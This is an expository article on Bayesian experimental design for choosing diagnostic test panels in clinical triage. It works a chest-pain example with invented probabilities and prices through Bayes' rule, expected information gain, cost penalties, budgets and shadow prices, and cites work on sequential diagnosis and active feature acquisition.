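# Choosing the next diagnostic test panel under a budget: Bayesian experimental design for clinical triage

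## The problem: one patient, several possible panels, limited money and time

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing what to measure next. An investigator estimates how likely each possible explanation is, works out how each available measurement might change those probabilities, and chooses a measurement on that basis. In medicine, the explanations are diagnoses, and the measurements are questions, examinations and laboratory tests. The method suits triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, because staff know little about the patient at this early stage and every further test takes money and time.

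A panel is a group of tests or questions that a clinician or computer system requests together, at one price, and whose results arrive together. Each request for a panel is a query. Between queries, the system's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible diagnoses, given everything observed so far.

Older triage aids did not use probabilities. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes a colour-coded sheet from 1973 for women who came to the MIT health centre with a possible urinary tract infection. If staff ticked a red box, they had reached a conclusion; otherwise, the sheet suggested further tests. Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972) pointed out in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* that when a scheme branches on each answer in this way, a patient who gives one atypical answer may never be asked the most important questions. A system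 that keeps a probability for every diagnosis can recover from an odd answer, because the answer makes a diagnosis less likely without ruling out further questions about it.

### Why order tests in sequence

*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes a conflict in deciding how many tests to run. Each test lowers the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but it also costs money, takes skilled time and may cause discomfort or even danger. Testing in sequence eases the conflict, because the diagnostician can run a few tests, revise the probability of each diagnosis, and then decide whether another test is worthwhile. How much a test contributes depends on what the diagnostician has already learned. In an example from *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Borst, 1999), a chest X-ray provides more information when the doctor suspects tuberculosis than when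 the doctor suspects appendicitis.

Gorry tried the approach on twelve real case histories of primary bone tumours (tumours that begin in the bone). The program had to distinguish nine tumour types and could choose from thirty-two tests. It started each case with about nine easily observed facts, such as the patient's age and the tumour's location, and took the result of each test it chose from the case history. Gorry concluded from these and related experiments that sequential diagnosis can substantially reduce the number of tests. However, the tumour trial was small. It also assigned a cost of one unit to every test and 100,000 to any misdiagnosis, so it doesn't show how the program would behave when some tests cost far more than others.

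Doctors currently order too many tests for some patients and too few for others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, modeled each patient's probability of heart attack and compared it with the tests that doctors ordered and with what later happened to the patients. Doctors tested predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit, and they failed to test predictably high-risk ones. A triage system that only ordered fewer tests would not correct the second error, yet much of the argument for such systems concerns waste. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, for example, cite an estimate that 40 to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary.

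Running tests one after another means waiting for each result. According to a course text from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), clinicians order many of their tests at the same time. Borst adds that a day in hospital probably costs more than most tests, so an expensive but powerful test on the first day may save money. Panels are a compromise, since the tests within a panel run together and the system chooses the next tests only between panels.

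### A patient with chest pain

An adult arrives with chest pain. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that exactly one of three conditions is responsible: a strained chest muscle, painful but harmless; pneumonia, a lung infection; or pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot lodged in a lung artery. Two panels are available: an infection panel, which combines symptom questions with a finger-prick test and costs $10, and a clot panel, which costs $15. Each comes back positive or negative.

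| | Muscle strain | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any panel | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a positive infection panel ($10) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a positive clot panel ($15) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

All of these numbers are invented, prices included, and nobody should use them to treat a patient.

The top row gives the prior probabilities, which apply before the result in question and which doctors often call pre-test probabilities. The lower rows describe how the panels behave, and we can get two standard measures of accuracy from them. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive result in a patient who has the condition, so the infection panel has a sensitivity of 0.80 for pneumonia and the clot panel 0.95 for embolism. Specificity is the chance of a negative result in a patient without the condition.

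With three conditions, specificity is harder to calculate because "does not have pneumonia" covers two groups. Out of 100 such patients, 70 have a strain and 5 have an embolism. On the infection panel, 63 of those with a strain and 3 of those with an embolism test negative, so the specificity for pneumonia is 66/75, or 0.88. The same panel would have a lower specificity in a clinic that saw more embolisms, so it is safer to use the whole row of the table than a single published specificity.

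### Bayes' rule, with one update in full

Bayes' rule turns a prior probability into a posterior probability, the one that applies once the result is in. For a diagnosis D and a result r, it reads:

P(D | r) = P(r | D) × P(D) / P(r)

The vertical bar means "given". P(D) is the prior, P(r | D) is the chance of the result in a patient with that diagnosis, and P(r) is the chance of the result across all diagnoses.

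Suppose the infection panel comes back negative. The chance of a negative is one minus the chance of a positive, which makes it 0.90 for strain, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.60 for embolism. Multiply each by its prior, add up the products, and divide each product by the total:

| | Prior | Chance of a negative | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.887 |
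| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.710 | 1 (before rounding) |

The probability of pneumonia has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.07, and the patient looks much more like someone with a pulled muscle. But the probability of embolism, the most dangerous possibility, has only fallen from 0.050 to 0.042. A positive result would have made pneumonia the most likely diagnosis at 0.690, with a pulled muscle at 0.241 and embolism slightly up at 0.069.

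The posterior from one panel serves as the prior for the next. If the system requests the clot panel and the result is positive, the same steps give probabilities of 0.779 for strain, 0.103 for pneumonia and 0.118 for embolism. Embolism remains unlikely despite the panel's 95% sensitivity, because it was rare to begin with and the panel is also positive in 30% of patients with strain.

This second step assumes that the two panels are independent within each condition, because it uses 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95 without adjusting them for the earlier negative. UCSF warns that when chained tests are not independent, the weight of each result depends on the results before it. For example, if both panels included a question about breathlessness, the calculation would count one complaint twice.

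Probabilities of zero also need care, because they can rule out a disease permanently. Gorry gives the case of a patient with a severe cough and a sore ankle. Because no lung disease explains the ankle, a programmer might enter zero as the chance of a sore ankle in a patient with lung disease. Bayes' rule would then set this patient's probability of lung disease to zero, and no later result could raise it, since zero times anything is zero. Gorry's program dealt with this by sorting the findings into groups, each of which a single disease could explain, and working on one group at a time.

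### The general problem

The chest-pain case is a small instance of a problem with five parts:

- A list of possible diagnoses, Y, with a prior probability for each.
- Panels G₁ to Gₘ, together with the probability of each possible result under each diagnosis.
- A price cⱼ for each panel.
- A policy: a rule that takes the results so far and returns either the next panel to request or the instruction to stop.
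- A final answer, given after stopping, usually the most probable diagnosis.

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) sets out the problem in nearly this form and adds a free panel, G₀, for information staff already have at the start, such as the vital signs recorded on admission. The policy may use only results that have already arrived.

One policy for the chest-pain patient would be to order the infection panel first, and the clot panel only if the infection panel is negative. The infection panel is negative 71% of the time, so the average bill is $10 + 0.71 × $15 = $20.65, compared with $25 for ordering both panels for everybody. But this policy is less safe, because 40% of patients with an embolism test positive on the infection panel and so never get the clot panel.

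Whether that is a good bargain depends on the policy's goal, which differs between published versions of the problem. Gorry sought to minimise the cost of testing plus the cost of misdiagnosis, with a separate figure for every possible confusion of one condition with another. Borst quotes an example in which calling a malignant tumour benign costs 1,000,000 units and the opposite mistake costs 100,000. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly adds a penalty for wrong answers to a weighted charge for spending, with an optional budget that no patient may exceed. Bingham instead scores a policy by how much it reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average and within a budget. That score treats all confusions alike, even though mistaking a strain for pneumonia and mistaking an embolism for a strain have very different consequences for the patient.

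All these versions simplify clinical practice. Gorry lists his assumptions in his doctoral thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967): the patient is in one of a finite number of known states, test costs are fixed and known, tests are accurate, and no test changes the patient's state. The single-state assumption is demanding because patients can have two diseases at once, and Borst warns that such a patient may fall between two disease profiles and go unrecognised. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues avoid this by treating every diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one and a patient can have both pneumonia and a clot.

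### Origins

The mathematics goes back to 1956, when the statistician D. V. Lindley proposed a measure of the information that an experiment provides. He took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and made it depend on what the experimenter knew beforehand, expressed as a prior probability distribution. Lindley meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge, not those that aim to reach a decision. The first computer programs to choose medical tests started from the need to make decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program with three parts: a store of medical knowledge, a function that interprets signs and symptoms, and a function that keeps reassessing which test to run next, given the costs of tests and of misdiagnosis. Borst reports that the store linked 35 diseases to 57 signs and symptoms, and that the program did worse on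 rarely seen conditions. It gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.26 for diseases with ten or fewer cases in the results, against 0.69 for diseases with more. Borst thought this might be chance, or might reflect poorer knowledge of rare diseases.

Thirty years after the program appeared, Borst still found its step-by-step approach unusual, since most diagnostic systems took in all the findings at once. Machine learning researchers now study the problem as active feature acquisition, which means choosing which facts ("features") to measure case by case. Schütz and colleagues distinguish it from static feature selection, which picks one set of measurements for everybody. They also distinguish it from active learning, where the measurements are usually available already and the correct answer for each training example costs money. Active feature acquisition, in its common form,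 assumes complete training records with known answers, so measurements cost money only for new cases. Some researchers still use the older name. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call their method Bayesian experimental design, and use large language models to simulate the results a test might give before anyone orders it.

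## Expected information gain: how much a panel should tell

Lindley built his measure on entropy, which Shannon introduced in 1948. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* connects Shannon's entropy with the problem of compressing data. Entropy also applies to medicine because a patient's disease and a test's result are both random variables, as Benish (2020) points out in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*. Their values are unknown, but each possible value has a probability.

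For a belief that gives each diagnosis y the probability P(y), the entropy is:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Σ is the sum over all diagnoses, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and measure in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

The quantity −ln P(y) measures how surprising it would be to learn that y is the true diagnosis. For the chest-pain patient it is 0.357 for muscle strain, which everybody expects, and 2.996 for pulmonary embolism. Entropy is the average surprise, with each diagnosis counting in proportion to its probability:

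0.70 × 0.357 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.746 nats

Entropy is zero when the diagnosis is certain. With three diagnoses, it reaches its maximum of ln 3, or 1.099 nats, when all three are equally likely. The patient's entropy of 0.746 nats is equivalent to having about 2.1 equally likely diagnoses. In Bingham's work on hospital admissions for 21 acute conditions, the prior entropy was 2.85 nats out of a possible 3.04.

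Swapping the probabilities of strain and embolism would leave the entropy at 0.746, so information gain does not measure benefit to the patient.

### Scoring the two panels

The expected information gain (EIG) of a panel is the average fall in entropy that its result would bring. The system calculates it before requesting the panel:

EIG = H(Y) − Σᵣ P(r) H(Y | r)

Here Σᵣ is a sum over the panel's possible results, P(r) is the chance of each result, and H(Y | r) is the entropy of the belief after that result. To calculate the sum, we apply Bayes' rule to every possible result, work out the entropy of each posterior, and average those entropies, weighted by P(r).

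| Possible result | Chance | Muscle strain | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection panel positive | 0.2900 | 0.241 | 0.690 | 0.069 | 0.7838 |
| Infection panel negative | 0.7100 | 0.887 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.4266 |
| Clot panel positive | 0.3825 | 0.549 | 0.327 | 0.124 | 0.9537 |
| Clot panel negative | 0.6175 | 0.794 | 0.202 | 0.004 | 0.5292 |

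For the infection panel, the average entropy after the result is 0.29 × 0.7838 + 0.71 × 0.4266 = 0.530, so the EIG is 0.746 − 0.530 = 0.216 nats. For the clot panel, the average is 0.3825 × 0.9537 + 0.6175 × 0.5292 = 0.692, so the EIG is 0.746 − 0.692 = 0.054 nats. The infection panel is about four times as informative and costs $5 less.

The clot panel scores badly, despite its high sensitivity, because embolism is rare in patients like this one and the panel is often positive without it. It would score better with a different starting belief. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) includes a graph showing how the EIG of two tests for one condition changes with the condition's prior probability. Suppose the patient has just had surgery and has a swollen leg, and the doctor puts the probabilities at 0.50 for strain, 0.10 for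 pneumonia and 0.40 for embolism. The clot panel's EIG then rises to 0.226 nats and the infection panel's falls to 0.120, which reverses their ranking.

The system therefore has to recalculate every score after every result. For the original patient, the clot panel's EIG drops from 0.054 to 0.043 nats if the infection panel comes back negative, and to 0.053 if it comes back positive. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report a larger drop in a hepatitis C case. At the start, the liver enzyme AST had the highest score, 0.316, and bilirubin came second with 0.191. After the AST result, bilirubin's score fell to 0.025, and no other remaining test scored above 0.03.

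Sensitivity and specificity can't produce such a ranking on their own, because they describe one condition at a time and don't account for the current belief. Benish notes that information measures have the further advantage of working when there are several possible diseases, or when a test gives many possible results or a continuous reading.

### Results that increase uncertainty

A positive infection panel raises the entropy of the patient's diagnosis from 0.746 to 0.784 nats. Pneumonia replaces strain as the most likely diagnosis, but its lead is no larger than strain's was, and embolism becomes slightly more likely. A positive clot panel instead raises the entropy to 0.954 nats. Neither increase means that ordering the panel was a mistake. Given either result, the doctor had been too confident in strain, and the updated probabilities are closer to the truth on average.

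Diagnoses are separate categories, so the change in entropy depends on the test result. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) works through a case where it doesn't, because both the unknown quantity and the measurement error follow normal distributions. Each measurement then shrinks the uncertainty by an amount that the experimenter can calculate in advance.

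*Optimal experimental design* (2024) states that observing something reduces entropy on average, though not necessarily for each result, and that the average reduction is zero only if the result is independent of the unknown quantity. The easiest proof uses a second way of writing EIG.

### The divergence form

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a result r, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is:

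D(r) = Σ P(y | r) ln [P(y | r) / P(y)]

It is zero if the result leaves the belief unchanged and positive otherwise. To see why it can't be negative, note that ln x is never more than x − 1. Therefore −D(r), which is Σ P(y | r) ln [P(y) / P(y | r)], is never more than Σ P(y) − Σ P(y | r) = 1 − 1 = 0. (If the result rules out some diagnoses, the first sum leaves them out and is smaller still.)

For a single result, divergence and the fall in entropy can be very different:

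| Infection panel | Chance | Fall in entropy | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.29 | −0.038 | 0.465 |
| Negative | 0.71 | 0.319 | 0.114 |
| Average | | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The positive result changes the belief the most, yet leaves it slightly more uncertain. The averages agree, and this is no accident of the numbers. Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives:

D(r) = −H(Y | r) − Σ P(y | r) ln P(y)

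Now average over the possible results:

Σᵣ P(r) D(r) = −Σᵣ P(r) H(Y | r) − Σ [Σᵣ P(r) P(y | r)] ln P(y)

The expression in square brackets is the average posterior probability of diagnosis y. If that average equals the prior P(y), the last term becomes −Σ P(y) ln P(y), which is H(Y), and the right-hand side equals the EIG. Since divergences are never negative, the EIG can't be negative, which proves the rule about averages.

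The proof depends on the posteriors averaging to the prior. Cheng and Huan use the same condition and derive it from Bayes' rule. P(r) × P(y | r) is the chance of the result and the diagnosis occurring together, and summing this over all results gives the chance of the diagnosis. For embolism and the infection panel, 0.29 × 0.069 + 0.71 × 0.042 gives the original 0.05. A doctor who reasons consistently cannot expect a test to make embolism more likely, because the prior should then already have been higher.

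Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues choose tests by expected divergence, and they argue that the entropy form can favour useless tests. In their example, a patient has a disease probability of 0.1. An informative test might raise this to 0.6, where entropy is higher, while a useless test would leave it at 0.1. But the example omits the informative test's negative result. If one patient in ten tests positive and moves to 0.6, the other nine must drop to about 0.044 for the posteriors to average 0.1. With both results included, the entropy and divergence forms each give the informative test 0.094 nats and the useless test zero. The objection holds only when the posteriors do not average to the prior, as may happen when a language model supplies the probabilities.

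The order of the prior and posterior in the divergence also matters. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues put the posterior first in their main formula, but the pseudocode in their appendix puts the prior first. For the infection panel, putting the prior first gives an average of 0.251 nats instead of 0.216. That average also becomes infinite whenever a possible result would rule out a diagnosis completely, so it can't replace EIG.

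### Predicting the result from the diagnosis

EIG is also called mutual information, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) defines it that way before listing several equivalent forms. It is "mutual" because, on average, a result gives as much information about the diagnosis as the diagnosis would give about the result. EIG therefore also equals the uncertainty about the panel's result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the doctor knew the diagnosis.

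| | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty left if the diagnosis were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection panel | 0.602 | 0.386 | 0.216 |
| Clot panel | 0.665 | 0.611 | 0.054 |

This form shows that the clot panel's result is harder to predict than the infection panel's, but most of that unpredictability is noise. Even when a patient is known to have pneumonia, the clot panel is as likely to come back positive as negative.

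*Optimal experimental design* describes "maximum entropy sampling", in which the experimenter picks the measurement whose outcome is hardest to predict. This leads to the same choice as maximizing EIG when every available measurement has the same noise. Here the noise differs, so maximum entropy sampling would choose the wrong panel.

### Adding up the gains from several queries

A system usually makes more than one query, and it chooses later panels in the light of earlier results. Different patients therefore end up with different panels, and it isn't obvious what the separate gains add up to. Bingham proves that they add up, in expectation, to the information in the whole record of requests and results, which he calls the transcript:

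Average of (EIG₁ + EIG₂ + … ) = H(Y) − average of H(Y | record)

EIG₁ is the score of the first panel requested, EIG₂ is the score of the second given the first result, and so on until the system stops. The scores add by a chain rule because each is the expected fall in entropy from before a query to after it. In the sum, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the entropy at the start minus the average entropy at the end. The policy must base each choice on results it already has, so that the choice of panel reveals nothing about the diagnosis beyond what those results reveal.

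Suppose the system requests both panels for every patient, and that they are independent within each condition. The infection panel brings 0.216 nats. The clot panel then brings 0.043 after a negative result and 0.053 after a positive one:

0.216 + 0.71 × 0.043 + 0.29 × 0.053 = 0.262 nats

Reversing the order gives the same total, with 0.054 nats from the clot panel and an average of 0.207 from the infection panel that follows it. Calculating the EIG of all four combinations of results in one step also gives 0.262.

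A common mistake is to replace the information in the record with an average over the sets of tests that patients received. Bingham gives a small example, adapted here to medicine. Two independent tests are each positive half the time, and a disease is present only when the first is negative and the second is positive. A quarter of patients have the disease, so the initial entropy is 0.811 bits. A policy runs the first test and orders the second only if the first is negative. This always establishes whether the disease is present, so the record contains the full 0.811 bits.

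Averaging over the sets of tests that patients receive underestimates the policy's expected information gain. Half the patients receive both tests, a set worth 0.811 bits, and the other half receive only the first test, which is worth 0.311 bits on its own. The average is 0.561 bits, a quarter of a bit too low. The error comes from using 0.311, which is an average over both results of the first test, when the policy stops only after a positive result, which settles the diagnosis.

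Averaging over sets can also slightly overstate the information gain. The policy that orders the infection panel first, and the clot panel only after a negative result, has an expected gain of 0.216 + 0.71 × 0.043 = 0.246 nats, but the average over sets is 0.71 × 0.262 + 0.29 × 0.216 = 0.248. The average is higher because the clot panel is less informative after a negative infection result than after a positive one, and this policy orders it only after a negative one.

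Cheng and Huan prove a matching result for divergences, with the cost of each experiment included, and show that it holds even when the policy decides when to stop. The equality again holds only on average. For a patient with a negative infection panel and then a positive clot panel, the divergences of the two steps are 0.114 and 0.058 nats, which add up to 0.172. The final belief is only 0.093 nats from the original one, because the second result partly undid the first. Reductions in entropy do add up for each patient. This patient's entropy falls from 0.746 to 0.427 and then rises to 0.680. In practice, someone training a system by trial and error can reward it either after every query or once at the end, since both schemes favour the same policies.

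### Why a panel needs one joint score

A panel's test results come back together, so the quantity to calculate is the expected information gain (EIG) of the combined result. Adding the EIGs of the individual tests can overestimate or underestimate it.

Adding the tests' separate scores overstates a panel's information when the tests overlap. In the extreme case, a panel asks the same question twice and the patient gives the same answer both times. If the question provides 0.216 nats, the sum is 0.432, even though the second answer adds nothing. The two chest-pain panels overlap only slightly, since their separate scores add up to 0.270 nats and their joint score is 0.262. Bingham proves that when tests are independent given the diagnosis, a test never becomes more informative on average after other results are known, so the sum is never less than the joint score.

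Without that independence, a panel can provide more information than the sum of its tests' individual scores. In Bingham's clearest case, a condition is present when exactly one of two findings is present, and each finding has a 50% probability. Either finding alone leaves the probability of the condition at 50%, so each scores zero, but the two together determine the diagnosis and score 0.693 nats. A system that summed single scores would give this panel zero and never request it. In a milder example, the unknown is the sum of two independent measurements and some noise, all with the same normal distribution. Each measurement scores 0.203 nats and the pair scores 0.549.

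Some real tests also provide more information together than the sum of their separate gains. Bingham searched MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one hospital, for such combinations. One of the strongest was troponin, a marker of heart damage, with the hormone cortisol, in patients who already had results for a blood culture and the clotting protein fibrinogen. The separate gains added up to about 76% of the joint gain. For most of the combinations he sampled, the figure was much closer to 100%, so adding up scores would often do little harm, but a system can't identify the exceptions without calculating their joint scores.

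Joint scores take more computation. A panel of ten yes-or-no tests has 1,024 possible results, and the results of a panel with continuous readings can't all be listed. Bingham's program therefore simulates 50 results for each panel and averages the entropies they lead to. In one experiment, using a limited number of simulations caused an error of 0.017 nats. An error of that size would hardly matter for the infection panel's expected gain of 0.216 nats, but it is about 40% of the clot panel's 0.043 after a negative infection panel.

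Adding a test to a panel never lowers the panel's expected information gain (EIG), because the average gain from an extra result is never negative. For the chest-pain patient, ordering both panels together has a higher EIG than ordering either one alone. A system that ranked options by EIG alone would therefore include every test that added any information, however little.

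## The cost penalty and the budget

To keep a system from ordering every informative test, its designers can take prices into account in four ways:

- A hard budget is a limit that no patient's bill may exceed.
- An average budget lets one patient's bill run over the limit if other bills run under it.
- A cost penalty lowers each panel's score in proportion to its price.
- A flat query charge lowers every panel's score by the same amount, whatever the price.

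*Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2019) illustrates the two budgets with a doctor and a malware scanner. The doctor's budget is an average across patients, because complicated diseases need more expensive tests than trivial ones. The scanner's operator has promised an answer within a fixed time, so every file has to meet the limit.

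The table applies each device to the chest-pain patient. It assumes that the laboratory also sells the two panels together, as one $25 query.

| Device | Setting | What the system orders | Average bill | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard budget | $20 for each patient | Infection panel | $10 | 0.216 |
| Average budget | $20 across patients | Infection panel for all, clot panel for some | $20 | 0.247 |
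| Cost penalty | 0.005 nats per dollar | Infection panel | $10 | 0.216 |
| Flat query charge | 0.05 nats per query | Both panels in one query | $25 | 0.262 |

Under the hard budget, the last $10 goes unspent because every remaining panel costs more than that. The average budget allows $2,000 for every 100 patients. Giving all of them the infection panel costs $1,000. The clot panel gives more information after a positive infection panel than after a negative one, so the 29 patients who test positive get it first, for $435. The remaining $565 pays for clot panels for about 38 of the 71 who test negative.

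Schütz and colleagues use the term "soft budget" for a cost penalty. It lets the system spend more on patients who are hard to diagnose, but users may struggle to choose its size. A hard budget is easier to understand, but some patients need more tests than it allows. A hard budget alone also doesn't reward the system for saving money, and in their hard-budget experiments every method keeps buying tests until the budget runs out.

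### Why a flat charge favours large panels

A flat charge subtracts the same amount from every panel's score, so it can't change the panels' ranking. A panel still always ranks at least as high as any smaller panel it contains, as it does with EIG alone.

With a penalty of 0.05 nats per query, the combined panel scores 0.212, the infection panel 0.166 and the clot panel 0.004, so the system orders the combined panel for every patient. If it ordered the infection panel alone and the result was negative, it would not then order the clot panel, because the gain of 0.043 nats would be less than the penalty for a second query. Those patients therefore get the clot panel only because it is bundled with the infection panel. With a penalty of 0.005 nats per dollar, the system instead orders the infection panel alone, because the combined panel's score falls to 0.262 − 0.125 = 0.137, below the infection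 panel's 0.166.

Many experiments can't reveal this problem. In most of their tests, Schütz and colleagues follow earlier researchers and assign every feature a cost of one unit, and on nearly all their datasets a query acquires a single feature, so a flat charge and a price penalty are the same.

A flat penalty suits burdens that arise once per query, such as a needle stick or the wait for a result. Designers can use it alongside a penalty based on price.

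### The price penalty, worked through

Bingham scores each panel as:

Score = EIG − λ × price

The penalty λ (lambda) is the expected information a panel must provide per dollar. At λ = 0.005 nats per dollar, a panel can cost up to $200 per expected nat. Before each query, Bingham's program excludes any panel that would exceed the hard budget and scores the rest. If no score is positive, it stops. Otherwise, it orders the panel with the highest score, updates the belief and repeats the process.

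| Belief | Panel | EIG | λ × price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Infection | 0.216 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| At the start | Clot | 0.054 | 0.075 | −0.021 |
| After a negative infection panel | Clot | 0.043 | 0.075 | −0.032 |
| After a positive infection panel | Clot | 0.053 | 0.075 | −0.022 |

The system orders the infection panel and then stops, whatever the result. After a negative result, its diagnosis is muscle strain, and the probability of embolism is 4.2%.

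The system buys the clot panel after a negative infection panel only if λ is below 0.043 / 15, or about 0.0029 nats per dollar. After a positive infection panel, the threshold is about 0.0036. Between these values, at 0.003 for example, only patients with a positive infection panel get the clot panel. This is the opposite of the policy we considered earlier, which orders the clot panel only after a negative result. The clot panel scores higher after a positive result because those patients' overall diagnosis is less certain.

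### The penalty as a shadow price

The price penalty may look arbitrary, but it follows from the average budget. Write V for a policy's expected information gain over the whole consultation and C for its average bill. The average-budget problem is to make V as large as possible while keeping C at or below a budget B. Lagrange's method, a standard technique for problems with a limit, replaces the limit with a charge on spending and maximises:

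V − λC

On average, information gains add up across panels, and so do prices. V − λC is therefore the average sum of the scores of all the panels ordered, each calculated when the system orders that panel. Bingham concludes that the scoring rule picks the panel that adds the most to V − λC at the current step. The rule is greedy because it does not account for which later panels a choice might make useful.

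Now let L(λ) be the highest value of V − λC that any policy can reach. For a policy within the budget, λ(B − C) is zero or positive, so:

V ≤ V + λ(B − C) ≤ L(λ) + λB

For every λ, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the gain of any policy within the budget. If each test has finitely many possible results, the lowest bound equals the gain of the best average-budget policy, provided the policy may make some choices at random. The λ that gives this lowest bound is the extra information that one more dollar of average budget would buy, a quantity economists call a shadow price.

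With an average budget of $20, an extra dollar per patient would go towards more clot panels after negative results. Each costs $15 and provides 0.043 nats of information, so the shadow price is about 0.0029 nats per dollar. The shadow price is 0.0216 when the budget is below $10, because extra money would go towards infection panels, and zero when it is above $25, because there are no more panels to buy.

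A hard per-patient budget has no constant shadow price. Raising the limit from $20 to $21 changes nothing, while raising it to $25 makes both panels affordable and adds 0.046 nats. Bingham therefore treats λ as the shadow price of the average budget only. He also bounds how much the information gained under the two budgets can differ when the system chooses fixed sets of tests. At $20, the nearest sets are the infection panel alone ($10, 0.216 nats) and both panels ($25, 0.262 nats). Giving both panels to a random two-thirds of patients and the infection panel alone to the rest costs $20 on average and yields 0.246 nats, about 0.03 more than the hard budget allows. Bingham's bound on this difference is the gap between the two sets, 0.046 nats.

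#### Finding λ from a budget

Janisch and colleagues consider λ unintuitive to set by hand, since users must try several values and see how much spending each one leads to. In their method, the user sets an average budget instead. The program raises λ when average spending is above the budget and lowers it when spending is below.

For the chest-pain patient and a $20 budget, this procedure never settles. When λ is just under 0.0029, every patient gets both panels and the average cost is $25. When λ is just over 0.0029, patients with a negative infection panel no longer get the clot panel, and the average falls to $14.35. The average would be exactly $20 only if a randomly chosen share of those patients got the clot panel. Janisch and colleagues point out that the best policy may need to be random in this way, but their learning algorithm produces only policies that always make the same choice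 in the same situation. When they detect such swings, they stop training and keep the best model that meets the budget, which here would leave $5.65 per patient unspent.

*Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition* (Wang, 2026) shares one budget across a group of intensive-care patients. The simplest version lists every possible purchase for every patient, ranks them by gain per dollar, and buys from the top until the money runs out. The gain per dollar at the cut-off is λ. If the purchases do not affect one another, the only loss comes from the first item that no longer fits. As a share of the best possible gain, that loss is at most the price of the most expensive item divided by the total budget. With a budget of $20 per patient for 1,000 patients and a top price of $15 for a panel, the limit is $15/$20,000, or 0.075%.

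But one test result usually changes how useful another would be. For larger budgets, Wang's program therefore spends up to 55% of the money on at most one panel per patient and allocates the rest after the results come back. Triage patients arrive one at a time, so a hospital using the method in triage would have to estimate the cut-off from earlier patients.

### How far short the system can fall

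The scoring rule is greedy and λ belongs to the average budget, so the system may do worse than the best policy under a hard budget. In October 2026, Bingham published a bound on the shortfall:

Best gain under the hard budget − the system's gain ≤ λ(B − C) + Δ

Here C is the system's own average bill. The first term, the budget slack, is the unspent money multiplied by λ. The second, Δ (delta), is the greedy gap, which is the difference between L(λ) and the system's V − λC. A policy that never exceeds B also has an average bill within B, so its gain cannot exceed L(λ) + λB. Replacing L(λ) with V − λC + Δ proves the bound.

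With a hard budget of $25, the best policy orders both panels and gains 0.262 nats. At λ = 0.005, the system spends $10 and gains 0.216 nats. The greedy gap is zero because no other policy for this patient has a higher V − λC. The bound is therefore 0.005 × (25 − 10) = 0.075 nats, while the true shortfall is 0.046. At λ = 0.003, the system spends $14.35 on average, and the bound of 0.032 is close to the true shortfall of 0.030.

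The greedy gap can also be large, as in the earlier example of a condition that is present when exactly one of two findings is present, where each finding is as likely to be present as absent. If each finding costs $10 to check and λ is 0.005, checking both is worth 0.693 − 0.100 = 0.593 nats. But neither finding is informative alone, so the system checks neither, and the gap is the full 0.593 nats.

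#### What can be calculated

For small problems, a computer can find L(λ) by trying every option. Bingham did this for 4,000 invented problems with three to six tests each. The bound held every time, and the greedy gap averaged 0.006 nats. Most of the excess in the bound came from money the system left unspent.

These checks may underestimate the greedy gaps, because the formula Bingham gives for the search covers only fixed sets of tests, whereas L(λ) in the theorem also covers policies that choose the next test based on the last result. For the chest-pain patient at λ = 0.003, the best fixed set is worth 0.187 nats after the penalty and the best adaptive policy is worth 0.188. The difference is small here but could be larger in other problems.

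Bingham's hospital data have 30 panels, which makes more than a billion possible sets and far more policies, too many to calculate the greedy gap. Bingham accepts that the formula provides no numerical guarantee without it. The budget slack is still easy to calculate. The scoring rule spent an average of $20.30 out of $30 at λ = 0.005, so the slack is about 0.049 nats.

For tests with equal prices, Bingham shows that the greedy gap is at most e^(−γ) times the information in all the tests together, a limit that needs no search. Gamma (γ) reaches 1 when no group of tests gives more information together than the sum of what each test gives separately. He writes that the gap disappears as γ approaches 1, but the formula still allows a gap of 37% of the total information at γ = 1, because e^(−1) is 0.37.

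### Subtracting the price or dividing by it

Another score divides the expected gain by the price. Schütz and colleagues use this ratio for all the one-step methods in their benchmark. A panel's ratio is above λ exactly when its difference score, EIG − λ × price, is above zero. The same panels are therefore worth buying under either score, but the order in which to buy them can differ.

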